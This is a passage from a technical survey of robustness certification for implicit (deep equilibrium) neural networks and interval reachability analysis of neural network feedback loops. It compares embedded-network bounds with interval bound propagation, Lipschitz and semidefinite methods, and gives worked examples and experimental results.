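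These growing weights make the Lipschitz formula of 2021 looser. If the output is x₃, the chain's true Lipschitz constant is 100, but the formula gives 800 with the weights above and 675 with the best possible ones. With k hidden layers and one norm weight per layer, the formula's best value is k^k/(k − 1)^(k−1) times the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, or roughly 2.7k times. For a feedforward network, multiplying the layers' constants is therefore simpler and gives a tighter bound.

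The embedded box does not have this problem, because the embedded equations do not contain η. No neuron in a feedforward network is connected to itself, so the diagonal of A is zero. The Metzler part ⌈A⌉ therefore equals A⁺, and ⌊A⌋ equals A⁻. The bounds on the first layer depend only on the input box, and the bounds on each later layer depend only on those of the layer before it. Solving the embedded equations by substitution therefore reproduces the IBP rule layer by layer and gives the same output box.

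The iteration also finishes in at most k steps from any starting point, because α* = 1 allows full steps and each one makes one more layer correct. For these networks, contraction theory adds no precision, and the embedded box has the same wrapping losses as the IBP box.

### Infinite depth: a smaller box

The third theorem covers implicit networks, where IBP applies its one-layer rule to the same layer again and again. If the passes converge, the limit satisfies

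x̲ = Φ(A⁺x̲ + A⁻x̄ + B⁺u̲ + B⁻ū + b)

x̄ = Φ(A⁺x̄ + A⁻x̲ + B⁺ū + B⁻u̲ + b).

The embedded equations use ⌈A⌉ where IBP uses A⁺, and ⌊A⌋ where IBP uses A⁻. The matrices in each pair differ only where a_ii is negative, meaning that a neuron inhibits itself. When updating each of that neuron's bounds, IBP multiplies a_ii by the opposite bound, while the embedded network multiplies it by the same bound. If A has no negative diagonal entries, the two sets of equations are the same.

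Davydov and colleagues assume that the spectral radius of |A| is below 1. The IBP passes then converge to a single box, and by the theorem, the embedded box lies inside it.

To see why, start the embedded iteration from the IBP solution, with lower bounds p̲ and upper bounds p̄. For a neuron with a negative self-weight, the embedded equation for the lower bound contains a_ii p̲_i where the IBP equation contains a_ii p̄_i. This raises the argument of the activation by

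|a_ii| (p̄_i − p̲_i),

which is never negative. Activations never decrease, so the embedded map returns a lower bound of at least p̲_i. By the same reasoning, it returns an upper bound of at most p̄_i. The first averaged step can therefore only move the bounds inward. Steps no longer than α* preserve inclusion, so each later box lies inside the one before it. The boxes shrink towards the embedded solution, which must lie inside the IBP box.

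The preprint's proof sets α* to 1, which is correct only if no neuron inhibits itself, and in that case the theorem is trivial because the two boxes are equal. The theorem still holds by the argument above, which is also slightly more general. That argument requires only μ(A) < 1 and a solution of the IBP equations with p̲ ≤ p̄, so any such solution contains the embedded box even if the spectral radius of |A| is above 1.

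The single neuron x = ReLU(−ax + u) inhibits itself with strength a ≥ 0. Its equilibrium for u in [1, 2] is u/(1 + a), and the embedded box is exact for every such a.

| Self-inhibition a | True range and embedded box | IBP box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| 0.2 | [0.833, 1.667] | [0.625, 1.875] |
| 0.5 | [0.667, 1.333] | [0, 2] |
| 0.9 | [0.526, 1.053] | [0, 2] |

As a rises, the true range becomes narrower and the IBP interval becomes wider, until ReLU stops the lower bound at 0. While the neuron stays on, the IBP interval is (1 + a)/(1 − a) times as wide as the true range. In the two-neuron example of December 2021, the self-weights of −1/4 alone account for the difference between the IBP box and the embedded box.

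In a network with many neurons that all stay on, the widths of the IBP box are (I − |A|)⁻¹|B|(ū − u̲). The widths of the embedded box are given by the same formula with M in place of |A|.

The IBP box would be exact if the input could change from one layer to the next. With a = 0.5 and an input that alternates between 1 and 2, the layers alternate between 0 and 2, which are the two ends of the IBP box. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) proved that interval arithmetic is exact for any one-dimensional linear recurrence of this kind, whatever the sign of its coefficient. An implicit network receives the same input in every layer, so these alternating states never occur at its equilibrium. The embedded network excludes them because it follows the continuous-time system, in which the state cannot jump across the equilibrium.

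### When the IBP equations have several solutions, or none

With stronger self-inhibition, the IBP equations can stop determining a box at all. Take a = 3, so that x = ReLU(−3x + u), again with u in [1, 2]. The equilibrium is u/4, and both the true range and the embedded box are [0.25, 0.5]. The IBP equations are

x̲ = ReLU(−3x̄ + 1)

x̄ = ReLU(−3x̲ + 2).

One solution is x̲ = 0 and x̄ = 2, which gives a valid but loose box. Two more solutions are x̲ = 0.625 with x̄ = 0.125, and x̲ = 1 with x̄ = 0. In both, the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, so they do not describe a box.

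The result of the passes depends on the starting interval. From [0, 10], the first pass gives [0, 2], and later passes leave it unchanged. From [0, 0], the passes alternate forever between [1, 2] and [0, 0], neither of which contains any equilibrium of the network. Stopping after an odd number of passes would therefore give a lower bound of 1 on x, although x is never above 0.5.

Other networks have no valid IBP solution. Let A have the rows (−3, 2) and (2, −3), and let the same input u in [1, 2] enter both neurons with weight 1. Since μ(A) = −1, the network is well-posed, and both neurons settle at u/2. The embedded box is again exact, [0.5, 1] for each neuron. In the IBP equations, each self-weight of −3 multiplies the neuron's opposite bound, which forces both lower bounds to 0. Each upper bound must then equal twice the other plus 2, and no two non-negative numbers satisfy both equations.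 Starting from zero, the upper bounds after successive passes are 2, 3, 8, 18 and 38, and they grow without limit.

Jafarpour and colleagues had already pointed out that μ(A) < 1 does not, in general, make the IBP equations well-posed. This is because IBP moves a negative a_ii off the diagonal of the doubled matrix and into the block that connects the lower bounds to the upper ones. There the matrix measure takes its absolute value, so self-inhibition makes the condition harder to meet instead of easier. For any choice of norm weights, the measure of IBP's doubled matrix equals the norm ‖A‖ of the original. Averaging the IBP iteration therefore does not relax the condition, and the spectral radius of |A| must still be below 1.

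This condition is sufficient but not necessary. With a = 1.5, for example, the one-neuron equations have [0, 2] as their only solution. But there is no general guarantee when it fails, and training under the 2021 condition can easily produce networks that violate this one. The formula for NEMON weights relies on self-inhibition, and for the matrix it produced earlier, with rows (−1.1, 2) and (−3, −2.1), the spectral radius of |A| is 4.1.

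### Restricting the network so that IBP converges

Two other groups kept the IBP equations and trained only networks for which those equations have one solution. Wei and Kolter (2022), in *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation*, introduced a layer called IBP-MonDEQ. They parameterised its weights so that the interval equations always have exactly one solution. They reported certified accuracy comparable to that of conventional networks of similar size. The boxes in their network converge even though it is infinitely deep, whereas those in a deep conventional network tend to grow from layer to layer.

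Li, Wang and Lin (2022) worked on the same problem concurrently in *CerDEQ*. They call the doubled IBP network the adjoint model and require it to contract in the Euclidean norm. If the box is described by its midpoint and width instead of its two bounds, then before the activation A⁺ + A⁻ = A multiplies the midpoint and A⁺ − A⁻ = |A| multiplies the width. The Euclidean norm of the doubled matrix is therefore the larger of ‖A‖₂ and ‖|A|‖₂, which is ‖|A|‖₂ because ‖A‖₂ never exceeds it. Both the network and its bounds converge if ‖|A|‖₂ < 1.

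This is stricter than the condition of Davydov and colleagues, because the Euclidean norm of a matrix is never smaller than its spectral radius. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 10) and (0.01, 0) has a spectral radius of 0.316 and a Euclidean norm of 10. It is also much stricter than the network itself needs to converge. A 45-degree rotation matrix has norm 1, but taking absolute values of its entries raises the norm to √2. For an orthogonal matrix with n rows, taking absolute values can raise the norm to √n.

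When Li and colleagues met the condition only by scaling A down, many of its singular values fell almost to zero during training, so the layer behaved as if it had fewer neurons. To prevent this, they replaced A after every update with an approximation to the nearest orthogonal matrix, whose singular values are all equal, and then scaled it down. In a short training run on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 32.8% with this step and 31.3% with scaling alone.

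Longer training, usually for 200 passes through the data, gave the following results at the same ε:

| Network | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CerDEQ | 49.7% | 35.0% |
| Convolutional network, seven layers | 48.3% | 34.4% |
| Wide ResNet | 48.1% | 34.1% |
| IBP-MonDEQ | not given | 33.1% |
| ResNeXt | 46.3% | 33.1% |

Li and colleagues ran CerDEQ and the three conventional models five times each. They took the figure for IBP-MonDEQ, which trained for 280 passes, from Wei and Kolter. CerDEQ's lead over the convolutional network is only about twice the variation between runs. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, CerDEQ's best certified accuracy at 8/255 was 5.6%, compared with 4.6% for the convolutional network and 5.8% for a network whose neurons compute infinity-norm distances.

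Davydov and colleagues objected that such conditions limit what a network can represent. This limit seems to matter less when the aim is certified accuracy, since CerDEQ matched conventional networks despite its strict condition. But restricting the weights can still lower certified accuracy, which fell from 33.3% to 28.3% when Li and colleagues imposed orthogonal weights on the seven-layer convolutional network. They concluded that orthogonal weights reduce the harm from the scaling without removing it.

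Since CerDEQ uses ReLU and its condition implies that the spectral radius of |A| is below 1, the third theorem applies to it directly. Replacing the adjoint model with the embedded network would never give larger boxes and would take the same amount of computation per step. The gain would probably be small for the trained networks, because a self-weight is only one of many connections into each neuron. It could be larger if training used the embedded network from the start, since training would then encourage self-inhibition instead of discouraging it.

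### Certifiers that do not use boxes

Other certifiers use sets that can represent how neurons' values vary together. These certifiers matter most for Winston and Kolter's monotone networks, because neither the embedded network nor IBP has a guarantee for monotone networks that fail the infinity-norm condition.

The first certifier designed for these networks beyond a Lipschitz bound came from Chen, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*. It relies on the fact that polynomial conditions can describe ReLU exactly. The equation x = ReLU(z) holds if and only if

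x ≥ 0, x ≥ z and x(x − z) = 0.

An implicit network has one layer of such equations, while a deep conventional network has many. Finding the worst output under these conditions is still a non-convex problem because they contain products of variables. A semidefinite relaxation replaces each product of two variables with a new variable and requires the matrix of these new variables to be positive semidefinite, as a matrix of actual products of real numbers would be. The resulting problem is convex, and its optimum is a valid bound.

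For the neuron x = ReLU(−3x + u), the conditions are x ≥ 0, 4x ≥ u and x(4x − u) = 0. When u is in [1, 2], written as (u − 1)(2 − u) ≥ 0, the relaxation gives the exact range of x, [0.25, 0.5]. In larger networks, the relaxation's matrix contains the products of different neurons' values, so it can represent some of the dependence between neurons that is lost when using a box. Chen and colleagues developed three versions, one to bound the margin between scores, one to bound the Lipschitz constant, and one to find an ellipsoid that contains the outputs.

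The drawback of the semidefinite approach is the amount of computation it requires. In its simplest form, the matrix has one row for each neuron, one for each input, and one more, so a network with 100 neurons that takes the 784 pixels of a small image needs 885 rows. The embedded network for the same problem has 200 unknowns. Davydov and colleagues consider the semidefinite approach too much computation for training, where every update would require new bounds.

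Chen and colleagues now describe a 2023 method by Müller and colleagues as the state of the art. It uses abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis, to run the iteration that solves for the hidden state on sets of values instead of single values. Program analysis normally has to cover every intermediate state, but a certificate for an implicit network only has to cover the final one, so the sets can shrink as the iteration proceeds. Once a step maps a set into itself, that set contains the equilibrium for every input in the box, and further steps can tighten it. The large starting box for the embedded iteration works on the same principle.

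The sets are zonotopes, the shapes produced by applying a linear map to a cube. Rotated squares and the diagonal of a square are both zonotopes, so this method can represent neurons that rise and fall together. Linear maps turn zonotopes into other zonotopes without losing precision. The loss comes from the activations and from the simplifications that keep the description short. Checking whether one zonotope contains another is difficult in general, so Müller and colleagues designed a special type for which the check is efficient. The method requires the iteration to converge to a unique solution, which the Euclidean condition ensures. Compared with the best earlier certifiers for monotone networks, the method was about 100 times as fast, handled networks about ten times as large, and achieved certified accuracies 25% higher.

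*Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models* (2024) replaces interval and Lipschitz bounds with randomized smoothing, which doesn't propagate a set. The smoothed classifier labels many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote, and the size of the majority determines how far the input can move before the vote could change. The only condition on A is that the network can be evaluated. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, holds with high probability rather than certainty, and usually concerns the Euclidean norm. On a CIFAR-10 image, a Euclidean radius of 0.5 guarantees a box with ε of only about 2.3/255. Li and colleagues also note that the sampling is slow for each test image.

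The choice of set can determine whether a certificate exists, as Xie and Alanwar show for recurrent models, which read a text one token at a time and update a state of fixed size. In their example, the state obeys x_(t+1) = Ax_t + Bu_t, where A has the rows (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6), both entries of B are ½, and each input lies in [−ε, ε]. Multiplying by A rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by about 15%, so the state stays within 4.7ε of zero. The half-width of the IBP box is 2.5ε(1.2^t − 1), which exceeds 22,000ε after 50 steps. The embedded network cannot help here because A has no negative diagonal entries and its measure is 1.2 even with the best weights. A disk, which keeps its shape under rotation, stays within the 4.7ε limit.

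Boxes are the right choice for other recurrent models, such as Mamba, a widely used architecture in which each coordinate of the state evolves separately and its multiplier is never negative. Xie and Alanwar proved that boxes then lose no precision from one token to the next, except in computing the intervals for each step's multipliers and inputs.

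## 2021 and 2022: experiments on certification and robust training

The theorems guarantee that the embedded box is valid and never larger than the boxes from the 2021 Lipschitz formula or from IBP, but how much smaller it is on a trained network has to be measured by experiment. Jafarpour, Davydov and their co-authors ran such experiments for four papers in 2021 and 2022. They worked mainly with MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, and with networks of 100 hidden neurons.

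### Accuracy under three conditions

In the first experiment, Jafarpour and colleagues compared three conditions for keeping an implicit network well-posed: their own, Winston and Kolter's Euclidean condition, and the norm bound of El Ghaoui and colleagues, all with a limit of 0.95. They trained ReLU networks five times under each condition, for ten epochs (passes through the training data) each time.

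| Condition | Best test accuracy, mean of five runs | Steps to solve for x | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ(A) ≤ 0.95 (NEMON) | 97.72% | 12 | 9.8 |
| μ₂(A) ≤ 0.95 | 97.62% | 17 | 9.5 |
| ‖A‖ ≤ 0.95 | 97.21% | 10 | 5.8 |

The first two differ by 10 images in 10,000, which is less than the sampling error of about 15 images for a test set of this size. The norm bound does worse by another 41 images, but training takes only about 60% as long. On this task, the larger set of allowed matrices improves the result by about half a percentage point.

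The solver stopped after 12 steps on average, much sooner than its guarantee implies. If μ(A) is at its limit of 0.95, the best guaranteed rate is one decimal digit of accuracy for every 45 steps.

### A smaller Lipschitz bound and stronger attacks

The same paper tried to make the networks robust by penalising the Lipschitz bound during training. These networks had an extra matrix D that carried the input straight to the output, y = Cx + Du, so the penalty was

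λ · [ ½(‖B‖² + ‖C‖²) / (1 − max(μ(A), 0)) + ‖D‖ ],

where λ sets its strength. The sum of squares replaces the product ‖B‖‖C‖, which it always equals or exceeds, because it gives a convex function. Even at λ = 10⁻⁵, the penalty reduced the Lipschitz bound by two orders of magnitude.

The effect on actual attacks was mixed. One attack, which is the same for every network, moves each pixel by ε towards its inverted value, making dark pixels lighter and light ones darker. NEMON lost less accuracy under it than the other two models, and larger values of λ helped further. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the image and moves each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Under FGSM, the networks with λ = 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ were the least robust of all, worse than with no penalty. Only λ of about 0.003 and above helped, and it lowered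 the accuracy on unperturbed images. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the FGSM step many times and keeps the result inside the box, gave similar results.

A bound can fall a long way without the network becoming less sensitive. A μ(A) near 0.95 contributes a factor of about 20 to the bound, and training can remove most of that factor by lowering μ(A), regardless of how sensitive the network is in the worst input direction. The margins between scores may also shrink. In a follow-up test, Jafarpour and colleagues replaced D with a constant offset and lowered the limit on μ(A) to 0.05. A light penalty, λ = 10⁻⁴, made the network much more robust to FGSM with almost no loss of accuracy, while heavier penalties made both robustness and accuracy worse. Without any penalty, Winston and Kolter's model was slightly more robust than NEMON in this version of the test.

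The CIFAR-10 networks had a single convolutional layer of 81 channels and were trained for 40 epochs, with μ(A) ≤ 0 for NEMON and μ₂(A) ≤ 0 for the Euclidean model. NEMON needed 10 solver steps and the Euclidean model 5, but each NEMON step took less computation, and an epoch took 75 seconds instead of 102. Under FGSM at ε = 0.1, NEMON had 39% accuracy and the Euclidean model 35%. A NEMON network with λ = 10⁻⁴ had 66% accuracy on unperturbed images, lower than either of the others, but at ε = 0.15 it had 29%, against 24% for the Euclidean model.

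These figures probably overstate the robustness of all three. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. At 8/255, a larger network that Melis and colleagues trained against attacks kept 42% under AutoAttack, a suite of attacks much stronger than FGSM. Networks without such training are unlikely to be nearly as robust at three times the radius, so FGSM probably missed many inputs that would have fooled them.

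NEMON also had higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the Lipschitz margin test. Part of this lead comes from converting the Euclidean model's Lipschitz constant to the infinity-norm, which multiplies it by about 55.

### Certifying one trained network

In the paper that introduced the embedded network, Jafarpour and colleagues tested it on a single NEMON network with 100 neurons. They trained the NEMON network on MNIST for 15 epochs with μ(A) ≤ 0 and no robust training. They then applied four certificates to all 10,000 test images and averaged the running times over ten trials.

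| Certificate | Time for 10,000 images |
|---|---|
| Lipschitz margin test | 2.25 s |
| Embedded network, separate score bounds | 9.09 s |
| Embedded network, relative classifier variable | 11.29 s |
| Interval bound propagation | 218.10 s |

The embedded network certified more images than the Lipschitz test, and the relative classifier variable, which bounds the differences between scores directly, certified still more. The theorems already imply this order, but the experiment shows that the differences are visible on a trained network. Computing the box took about a millisecond per image. This is about four times as long as an ordinary evaluation of the network, judging by the time for the Lipschitz test, which consists mainly of one evaluation. It is more than the two forward passes estimated in theory, but still fast.

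IBP certified no image at any ε they tried. This is a weaker result than it looks, because the constraint on the network all but ensures it. With equal norm weights, μ(A) ≤ 0 means that

a_ii ≤ −Σ_{j≠i} |a_ij|,

so each neuron must inhibit itself at least as strongly as all the other neurons together act on it. Negative self-weights are the one case in which IBP does worse than the embedded network, because it pairs them with the opposite bound.

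If the 99 connections into each neuron have an average strength of only 0.01, they add up to 0.99, so the self-weight is −0.99 or lower and every row of |A| sums to at least 1.98. The spectral radius of |A| is therefore also at least 1.98, about twice the limit below which the IBP passes are sure to converge. The running time of 218 seconds, 24 times that of the embedded network, suggests that the passes did not converge and continued until they reached a cap.

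The limit of 0 was a reasonable choice for the Lipschitz bound, but it also favors the embedded network in this comparison. A fairer test would use a network on which both methods converge, such as one of those that Wei and Kolter trained for IBP. The IBP code may also have contained the error that affects the paper's two-neuron example, although correct code would probably have failed on this network too.

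The more important limitation is in the embedded network itself. Jafarpour and colleagues attacked the same network with FGSM and PGD and found that the share of images it still classified correctly was well above the share they could certify, especially for larger ε.

Gaps like this are common in networks whose training ignored the bounds, even with far more powerful certificates. In 2026, Melis and colleagues trained an MNIST network against attacks, and it still classified 98.97% of the test images correctly under AutoAttack at ε = 0.1. They then ran a complete verifier, a program that splits the problem into cases until it finds a proof or a counterexample. It failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds.

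### Training the network for its own box

The remedy is to include the box in the training objective. Gowal and colleagues had done this for feedforward networks, and Davydov and colleagues did it for implicit networks in 2022.

The usual loss for a classifier is the cross-entropy. For an image with correct class i, it is

ℓ = log(1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(−(y_i − y_j))).

It depends only on the differences between the correct score and its rivals, and falls as any of them grows. The relative classifier variable supplies a lower bound z̲_j on each difference y_i − y_j, valid for every input within ε of the image. Substituting these bounds gives

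ℓ_worst = log(1 + Σ_{j≠i} exp(−z̲_j)),

which is at least as large as the loss at any input in the box. It may be larger than the true worst case, both because the bounds are loose and because different rivals may come closest at different inputs.

The training objective mixes the two losses and sums over the training images:

Σ [ (1 − κ) ℓ + κ ℓ_worst ], subject to μ(A) ≤ γ,

with κ between 0 and 1. For example, suppose that there are two rivals, that the differences at the image itself are 3 and 4, and that their lower bounds over the box are −1 and 1. The ordinary loss is 0.07 and the worst-case loss is 1.41. With κ = 0.75 the mixture is 1.07, nearly all of it from the box. Training can lower this number by separating the scores further or by making the box smaller.

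The constraint on A ensures that the box exists after every update. Training also adjusts the norm weights η, so they can be fitted to A. Each image now requires solving two equations, one for the network and another, twice as large, for its bounds.

Gowal and colleagues had found that the worst-case loss alone can make training unstable, so Davydov and colleagues introduced it gradually. For the first 10 epochs, ε and κ were both 0, so training was ordinary. From epoch 11 to epoch 20 they rose linearly to ε = 0.1 and κ = 0.75, and stayed there until epoch 40. The limit γ was 0.

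Davydov and colleagues compared the implicit networks with feedforward networks trained by IBP on the same schedule. The feedforward networks had five hidden layers of 100, 75, 50, 40 and 25 neurons and 93,200 parameters, while the implicit networks had 100 neurons and 89,710 parameters. In both designs, 78,400 of the parameters connect the pixels to the first 100 neurons. For each design, they trained five networks robustly and five in the ordinary way. The certified figure for ordinary training comes from the group's workshop paper of the same year. The mean results at ε = 0.1 were as follows.

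| Network and training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit, ordinary training | 0% | 8.04% |
| Implicit, trained with the embedded network | 83.13% | 85.84% |
| Feedforward, trained with IBP | 79.26% | not given |

Robust training raised the implicit networks' accuracy under attack from below 10%, the level of random guessing, to about 86%, and lowered their accuracy on unperturbed images by a few percentage points. It also nearly closed the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, so the box can understate the networks' robust accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points. Training had adapted the implicit networks to their bound, as it had adapted Gowal and colleagues' feedforward networks to theirs.

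The four-point lead over feedforward networks is harder to interpret. For a feedforward network, the embedded box and the IBP box are identical, so both designs in effect used the same bounding method. The difference must come from the architecture or from how well the training settings suited each design. The feedforward design was also not well suited to IBP, because IBP boxes tend to loosen with depth. Its last hidden layer had only 25 neurons to separate ten classes. A feedforward network with one or two wide layers might have done better.

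None of the four papers includes a direct test of the embedded network against IBP. Such a test would train the same implicit architecture once with each set of equations, restricting A for IBP so that its passes converge.

### Training with the Lipschitz bound instead

The workshop paper, which Jafarpour and colleagues presented at the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reviews the other three papers and adds a comparison between training with the embedded network and training with a penalty on the Lipschitz bound.

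As in the margin test, no score difference can fall by more than 2Lε within the box. The cross-entropy therefore cannot rise by more than 2Lε, so the ordinary loss plus 2Lε is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Jafarpour and colleagues replaced 2ε with an adjustable λ and tried 0 and five values from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. For ε = 0.1, this bound requires λ = 0.2, so all the values they tried were too small to guarantee it.

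They used the simpler formula for L, which contains the ratio of the largest norm weight to the smallest. Because they also required μ(A) ≤ 0, the formula's denominator was always 1. The penalty therefore depended on A only through the norm weights, whereas the embedded box depends on every entry of A.

| | Lipschitz penalty | Embedded network |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 15 | 40 |
| Seconds per epoch | 9.8 | 23.9 |
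| Seconds to certify 10,000 images | 2.25 | 11.29 |

Raising λ increased certified accuracy at larger ε but reduced accuracy on unperturbed images. With λ above 10⁻⁵, the networks had higher certified accuracy than Winston and Kolter's model for sizable perturbations. At λ = 10⁻⁵, certified accuracy was far below accuracy under attack.

Jafarpour and colleagues concluded that the Lipschitz approach is much faster and that the embedded network gives more accurate and more robust models. The total training times clearly support the first claim, at about 16 minutes for the embedded network and two and a half for the Lipschitz penalty. The second claim is plausible but less well controlled, because the two groups of networks differed in the length of training as well as in the loss, and each group was evaluated with a different certificate.

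### Certified accuracy since then

By 2026 standards, 83% at ε = 0.1 on MNIST is low. Melis and colleagues report the following certified accuracies for seven-layer convolutional networks trained with plain IBP and with their method, AD-CERT. They also list SortNet, an architecture with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

| Test | Plain IBP | AD-CERT | SortNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 98.26% | 98.53% | 98.14% |
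| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 93.80% | 93.98% | 93.40% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 55.99% | 65.08% | 56.94% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 35.28% | 35.84% | 40.39% |

At ε = 0.1, the IBP-trained networks have a certified accuracy 19 percentage points higher than the networks of 2022, although both use the same kind of bound in the training loss. The IBP-trained networks have convolutional layers and were tuned far more carefully, and their final certificates come from a stronger verifier than IBP. Any of these differences could easily have a larger effect than the four-point gap between the implicit and feedforward networks of 2022.

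Tuning alone can reverse the ranking of certified-training methods. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark that retrained many of these methods under equal conditions, found that the advantage of newer methods shrank considerably once the older ones were well tuned. For example, the tuned figure for plain IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is slightly above the 35.0% of CerDEQ, which had beaten its conventional rivals in 2022. Gaps this small are also hard to interpret because results vary between training runs. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, six runs of one method at 8/255 averaged 35.05%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.5 percentage points.

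The objective has changed less than the results. AD-CERT also minimises a weighted sum of two terms, one of which is the worst-case loss from IBP. The other trains the network to give an attacked image the same scores that a second network, previously trained against attacks, gives the clean image. The main difference is in the weights. Davydov and colleagues gave the worst-case term a weight of 0.75. On Tiny ImageNet, Melis and colleagues tried weights from 0.0005 to 0.05 and found that lowering the weight raised certified accuracy up to a point, after which accuracy fell sharply.

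Such small weights work because a complete verifier certifies the finished network, so the IBP box no longer has to be tight enough to prove robustness by itself. The implicit networks of 2022 were certified using only their embedded box, so training had to keep that box small.

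## 2023 to 2026: boxes that move in time, for networks inside feedback loops

A classifier labels an image once, so a single output box is enough to certify the label. When a network steers a vehicle, the vehicle's new position becomes the network's next input, so any looseness in the bounds at one moment carries over to the next. A proof of safety needs a box for every moment up to some final time, and these boxes together form a tube. If no box touches an obstacle and the last one lies inside the target area, every possible trajectory is safe.

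In this setting x is the state of a physical system, called the plant, such as the positions and velocities of a vehicle. The network N reads x and computes a command u, and w is a disturbance such as wind:

dx/dt = f(x, u, w), with u = N(x).

Substituting N(x) for u gives the closed loop, dx/dt = f(x, N(x), w). Its embedding system has one equation for each lower bound and one for each upper bound:

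dx̲_i/dt = a lower bound on f_i(z, N(z), w) over all z in the box with z_i = x̲_i and all allowed w

dx̄_i/dt = an upper bound on f_i(z, N(z), w) over all z in the box with z_i = x̄_i and all allowed w.

As before, one trajectory of the embedding bounds every trajectory of the closed loop that starts in the box. The hard part is computing the right-hand sides. Good tools exist for bounding networks and plants separately, but the result depends heavily on how one combines them.

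### When the controller becomes an adversary

The state of the plant dx/dt = x + u moves away from 0 without control, but the controller u = −2x makes the closed loop dx/dt = −x, which contracts at rate 1. If x lies between −r and r and a network verifier gives only the range of the controller's output, from −2r to 2r, the upper bound must allow for u = 2r at x = r. It therefore moves outwards at r + 2r = 3r, and the box grows like e^(3t). After two time units, the box is about 400 times its initial width, while the true set has shrunk to 14% of its initial width.

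The controller gives the command 2r only at x = −r, where that command pushes the state back towards 0. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) call this the input-output approach in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, and observe that it treats the controller as an adversary. Several earlier tools used it because it is fast and accepts any network.

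Their first improvement is to bound the network separately on each face of the box. The motion of the upper bound x̄_i depends only on the commands that the network gives where x_i = x̄_i. In the scalar example, this face is the single point r, where the command is −2r, so the upper bound moves at r − 2r = −r and the box shrinks at exactly the right rate. With more than one state, the other coordinates still vary over the face, so the bounds again lose some of the interaction between plant and controller.

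### Linear bounds on the network

To keep more of the interaction, one needs to know how the command varies with the state, and not only its range. CROWN, a verifier from 2018, bounds a network by linear functions of its input. If the argument z of a ReLU lies between −r and r, for example, then ReLU(z) lies between the lines z/2 and (z + r)/2. CROWN carries such lines back through the layers until it has bounds

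K̲x + k̲ ≤ N(x) ≤ K̄x + k̄

that hold for every x in the current box. The controller N(x) = 2ReLU(−x) − 2ReLU(x) is another way of writing −2x. For x between −r and r, the lines above give −2x − r ≤ N(x) ≤ −2x + r. These bounds are off by r, but they have the right slope.

A two-state example shows how much the slope helps. The plant is dx/dt = Ax + Bu, where A has the rows (−2, 1) and (1, −2), and the command acts only on the second state, so B is the column (0, 1). The controller is u = −3x₁ − 3x₂. Because the controller is linear, its linear bounds are exact, and all the looseness comes from how one combines it with the plant.

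In the second equation, the plant contributes +x₁ and the controller contributes −3x₁. Bounding the two separately takes the worst case of each, which requires x₁ to be at opposite ends of its interval, so uncertainty in x₁ enters with a factor of 1 + 3 = 4. Adding them first gives −2x₁ and a factor of 2. Starting from the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], the boxes at t = 1 have the following half-widths:

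| Method | Half-width of x₁ | Half-width of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible box | 0.113 | 0.076 |
| Plant and controller added first | 0.262 | 0.149 |
| Controller bounded on each face | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Controller bounded over the whole box | 2.99 | 11.8 |

Without a controller, both half-widths would be 0.368. The face-by-face method therefore proves that the controller does no harm here, but the method's bound reflects none of the controller's benefit.

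For a general linear plant, suppose that CROWN returns the same slope K for both bounds. Bounding on each face gives

dx̲/dt = (⌈A⌉ + ⌈BK⌉)x̲ + (⌊A⌋ + ⌊BK⌋)x̄ + B⁺k̲ + B⁻k̄,

and adding first gives

dx̲/dt = ⌈A + BK⌉x̲ + ⌊A + BK⌋x̄ + B⁺k̲ + B⁻k̄.

The equations for x̄ swap the upper and lower bounds as before, and a disturbance adds terms of the same kind. The two versions differ when the plant and the controller contribute opposite signs to an off-diagonal entry. Jafarpour and colleagues call the second version interaction-based and proved that, for linear plants, its box always lies inside the first version's.

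A nonlinear plant has no fixed A and B, so they use bounds on its Jacobian instead and expand f around a corner of the box. If x̲ is the lower corner, every state z in the box satisfies z − x̲ ≥ 0, so the smallest Jacobian entry always gives the smallest product. One can then insert the linear bounds on N, add up the coefficients of z, and separate the positive entries of the sum from the negative ones.

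Expanding around different corners gives different bounds, and intersecting them can give a much tighter bound. For the function x³ on [−1, 1], whose slope is between 0 and 3, the lower corner gives the range [−1, 5] and the upper corner gives [−5, 1]. Their intersection is the exact range, [−1, 1], whereas expanding around the midpoint gives [−3, 3].

The same equations cover neural ODEs, in which a network computes the velocity, dx/dt = N(x), as the special case f(x, u, w) = u. The two versions coincide here because there is no separate plant for the network to interact with. For a constant input, the differential equation behind implicit networks is also a neural ODE, and its embedding is the one from 2021.

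The method can also be applied to controllers that are not networks. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) covers safety filters, which solve an optimization problem at every state to correct unsafe commands. It replaces the filter with a network trained to reproduce the filter's solutions, bounds the resulting feedback loop with the 2023 embedding, then enlarges the boxes to account for the difference between the network and the filter.

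### Run times against rival tools

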